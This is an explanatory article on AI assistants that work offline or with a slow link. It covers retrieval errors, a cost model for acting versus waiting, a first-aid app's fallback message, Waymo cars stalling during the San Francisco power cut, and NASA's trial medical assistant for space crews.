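A poor search match can also keep a model from giving a good answer. In one example from *Offline-First Quantized AI*, the question was which maternal and newborn records to keep. The phone's search matched words rather than meaning and returned nutrition advice, so the model answered about diet.

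A store may help a model most by giving it a clearer basis for declining to answer. *Beyond the Document* (2026) tested an offline model with 0.8 billion parameters on 400 questions, 260 of them answerable. With a package of prepared knowledge, the model correctly answered 54.2% of the answerable questions, compared with 19.6% without it. It also correctly declined 135 of the other 140. Wrong or unauthorised answers fell from 56.3% of responses to 2.9%. The two versions also differed in training and in how they selected material, so the package may not account for the whole gain.

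### When to act and when to wait

Sometimes the assistant can't answer a question with what's on board, so it has to act on its best guess or wait for the link. Suppose the ship's engine has stopped and the assistant is 80% sure which part is faulty. Replacing the wrong part would cost $10,000, and each hour adrift costs $1,000. The manufacturer can confirm the diagnosis if the link returns.

Let *p* be the chance of being right, *L* the loss from an error, *c* the cost of waiting per hour and *T* the expected length of the outage in hours. Then

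expected cost of acting now = (1 − p)L

expected cost of waiting = cT

Acting costs 0.2 × $10,000 = $2,000 on average, so waiting is better if the outage is expected to last less than (1 − p)L/c, which is two hours here.

This assumes that the manufacturer is always right. If its advice is right with probability *q*, the limit becomes (q − p)L/c. With *q* at 95%, the limit falls to an hour and a half. If the manufacturer knows no more than the assistant, there is no reason to wait.

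An overconfident assistant acts too soon. If it estimates a 95% chance that it is right when the true figure is 80%, it will wait out only outages of up to half an hour. If it expects an outage to last an hour, it will act at an average cost of $2,000 when waiting would have cost $1,000. The error in the time limit is the overestimate of *p* multiplied by L/c, so poor calibration does the most harm where mistakes are expensive. If the wrong repair would cost $1 million, the same overestimate shortens the limit by 150 hours.

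The assistant can also wait a while and then reconsider. Suppose 90% of outages last ten minutes and the rest last a full day. The average is about two and a half hours, so under the simple rule the assistant would act immediately. But waiting ten minutes costs $167, and nine times out of ten the link then returns. If it doesn't, the assistant can act then. The average cost of this plan is $167 + 0.1 × $2,000 = $367, far less than the $2,000 for acting at once.

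A reversible partial action can be better still. Suppose the ship can anchor for $200, which cuts the cost of waiting to $300 an hour. In a four-hour outage, anchoring and waiting costs $1,400, the repair costs $2,000, and drifting costs $4,000. Anchoring is the cheapest choice for any outage between about 17 minutes and six hours.

However, a fallback has to suit the situation. *HandsOnAid* (Salvi, Muna and Mushfique, 2026) describes an offline first-aid assistant that runs a 2-billion-parameter model on a phone. In one version, the model checked its own answers, and the app replaced any that the model flagged as unsafe with a fixed message, which was the same for every emergency: don't move the person, don't give them medicine, food or drink, and keep checking that they are breathing and responding.

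Four AI judges scored answers to 41 questions. With the fallback, the number of answers that all four flagged as dangerous fell from four to two, but the number flagged by at least one judge stayed at nine. The fallback message also lacks specific instructions, such as telling the user to press on the wound if someone is bleeding heavily. An assistant for emergencies therefore needs a separate fallback for each kind of emergency that can't wait.

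Salvi and colleagues also tried retrieval, which raised the average score from 2.34 to 2.51 out of 5, a difference small enough that it could be due to chance. The search covered only examples the model had already trained on, so it added no new knowledge.

### Waymo's cars in the San Francisco power cut

On 20 December 2025, a power cut hit nearly a third of San Francisco and turned off traffic lights across the city. According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), its driverless cars can treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, and they crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. But the cars sometimes request outside confirmation that a choice is safe. The power cut caused a spike in these requests, and the resulting backlog caused delays that added to the congestion. Bloomberg Government's *Waymos Froze, Blocked Traffic During San Francisco Power Outage* (2025)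 describes videos of several cars stopped in the middle of the street with their hazard lights flashing.

Waymo's account describes slow replies rather than a lost connection, but the act-or-wait rule applies to both. On a normal day, asking makes sense because a reply takes only seconds and a mistake at a junction could kill someone. During the power cut, many cars asked at once, so the expected wait grew. As an invented example, suppose remote staff can answer 60 requests a minute but 90 arrive. The backlog grows by 30 a minute, so after 20 minutes a new request has 600 ahead of it and waits ten minutes.

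Each minute of waiting also became more disruptive. According to a commentary from Stanford's Center for Internet and Society, some robotaxis were blocking others, so freeing one car might require moving another first. A car that counts only its own delay will underestimate the disruption it causes by waiting.

Waymo responded by giving its cars information about regional power cuts, so that they can cross dark junctions more decisively. This raises *p* in the rule. A car that detects no lit signal may have missed one, but if there is a power cut in the district, the signal is very probably off. Waymo also said it was revising its confirmation rules, which it had set during early deployment, to suit a larger fleet. It didn't publish the number of requests, the waiting times or any test of the changes.

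During the power cut, Waymo paused its service and told the cars to pull over and park, then returned them to their depots in waves. Parking is better than stopping in a traffic lane because other vehicles can still pass. But the cars need a working connection to receive that instruction or information about power cuts. A car without one would need to carry the parking rule on board and detect the power cut itself, perhaps from several dark traffic lights in a row.

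### A medical assistant for crews far from Earth

On a mission to Mars, a signal can take up to 20 minutes each way, according to ITC.ua, so even an immediate reply from a doctor on Earth could take 40 minutes to arrive. *Harnessing Artificial Intelligence for Medical Diagnosis and Treatment During Space Exploration Missions*, from NASA, says crews will also have limited data transmission and few chances to restock supplies. NASA and Google have therefore built a trial system called the Crew Medical Officer Digital Assistant. According to Kelly (2025) in *How Google and NASA are testing AI for medical care in space*, they trained it on spaceflight literature and designed it to support the crew's medical officer, who still makes the decisions.

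The onboard computer limits the choice of model. Nelson, Al and colleagues (2025), in *Objective Structured Clinical Evaluation (OSCE)*, chose two models that fitted their hardware and gave them the kind of exam medical students take, which covers skills such as history-taking, clinical reasoning and treatment. Gemma 2 (27 billion parameters) scored 75% and Llama 3.1 (8 billion) scored 78.5%. Garcia, Marchetti and colleagues (2025), in *Doc-in-a Box*, replaced a 70-billion-parameter model with a 24-billion-parameter one that could run on a portable computer. They report 77–88% accuracy compared with a physician.

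Neither presentation gives the number of cases, so these are early results. The scores also can't be used as *p* in the act-or-wait rule, because a score of 80% could mean that the assistant missed a few minor steps with every patient or that it treated one patient in five dangerously.

The assistant originally depended on a cloud connection. Red Hat, which backs the software that runs the models, says the assistant now works fully disconnected and that researchers are testing it on the ground-based twin of a computer aboard the International Space Station. In May 2026, NASA reported connecting the assistant to a handheld ultrasound scanner during a simulated mission, and described an agreement to use medical reference data from the publisher UpToDate. The reference data would extend the local store. The scanner supplies new evidence about the patient, which no store can do. One part of the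 system can guide an untrained person through a scan of the kidneys or bladder, according to Ejenta's *Intelligent Systems to Support Crew Health and Performance During Earth-Independent Medical Operations*.

A spacecraft crew usually knows how long a reply will take, which makes the rule easier to apply than it was for Waymo's cars. If a crew member in stable condition may have a kidney stone, waiting an hour does little harm, and the crew can meanwhile scan the kidneys, relieve the pain and watch for changes. If someone is bleeding heavily, 40 minutes is far too long, and the medical officer has to act on the assistant's advice and their own training. The officer has to do the same in a long communications blackout, when, as Garcia and colleagues note, mission control is uninformed and can't advise.

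In any of these cases, the crew can prepare a report for Earth while they treat the patient. If the link is down, the computer can hold the report and send it later, as the maternal-health assistant in *Offline-First Quantized AI* does with its records. In 46 of 47 checks made after that assistant reconnected, its queued records had arrived. Once the crew's report arrives, doctors on Earth could correct the treatment while there is still time.
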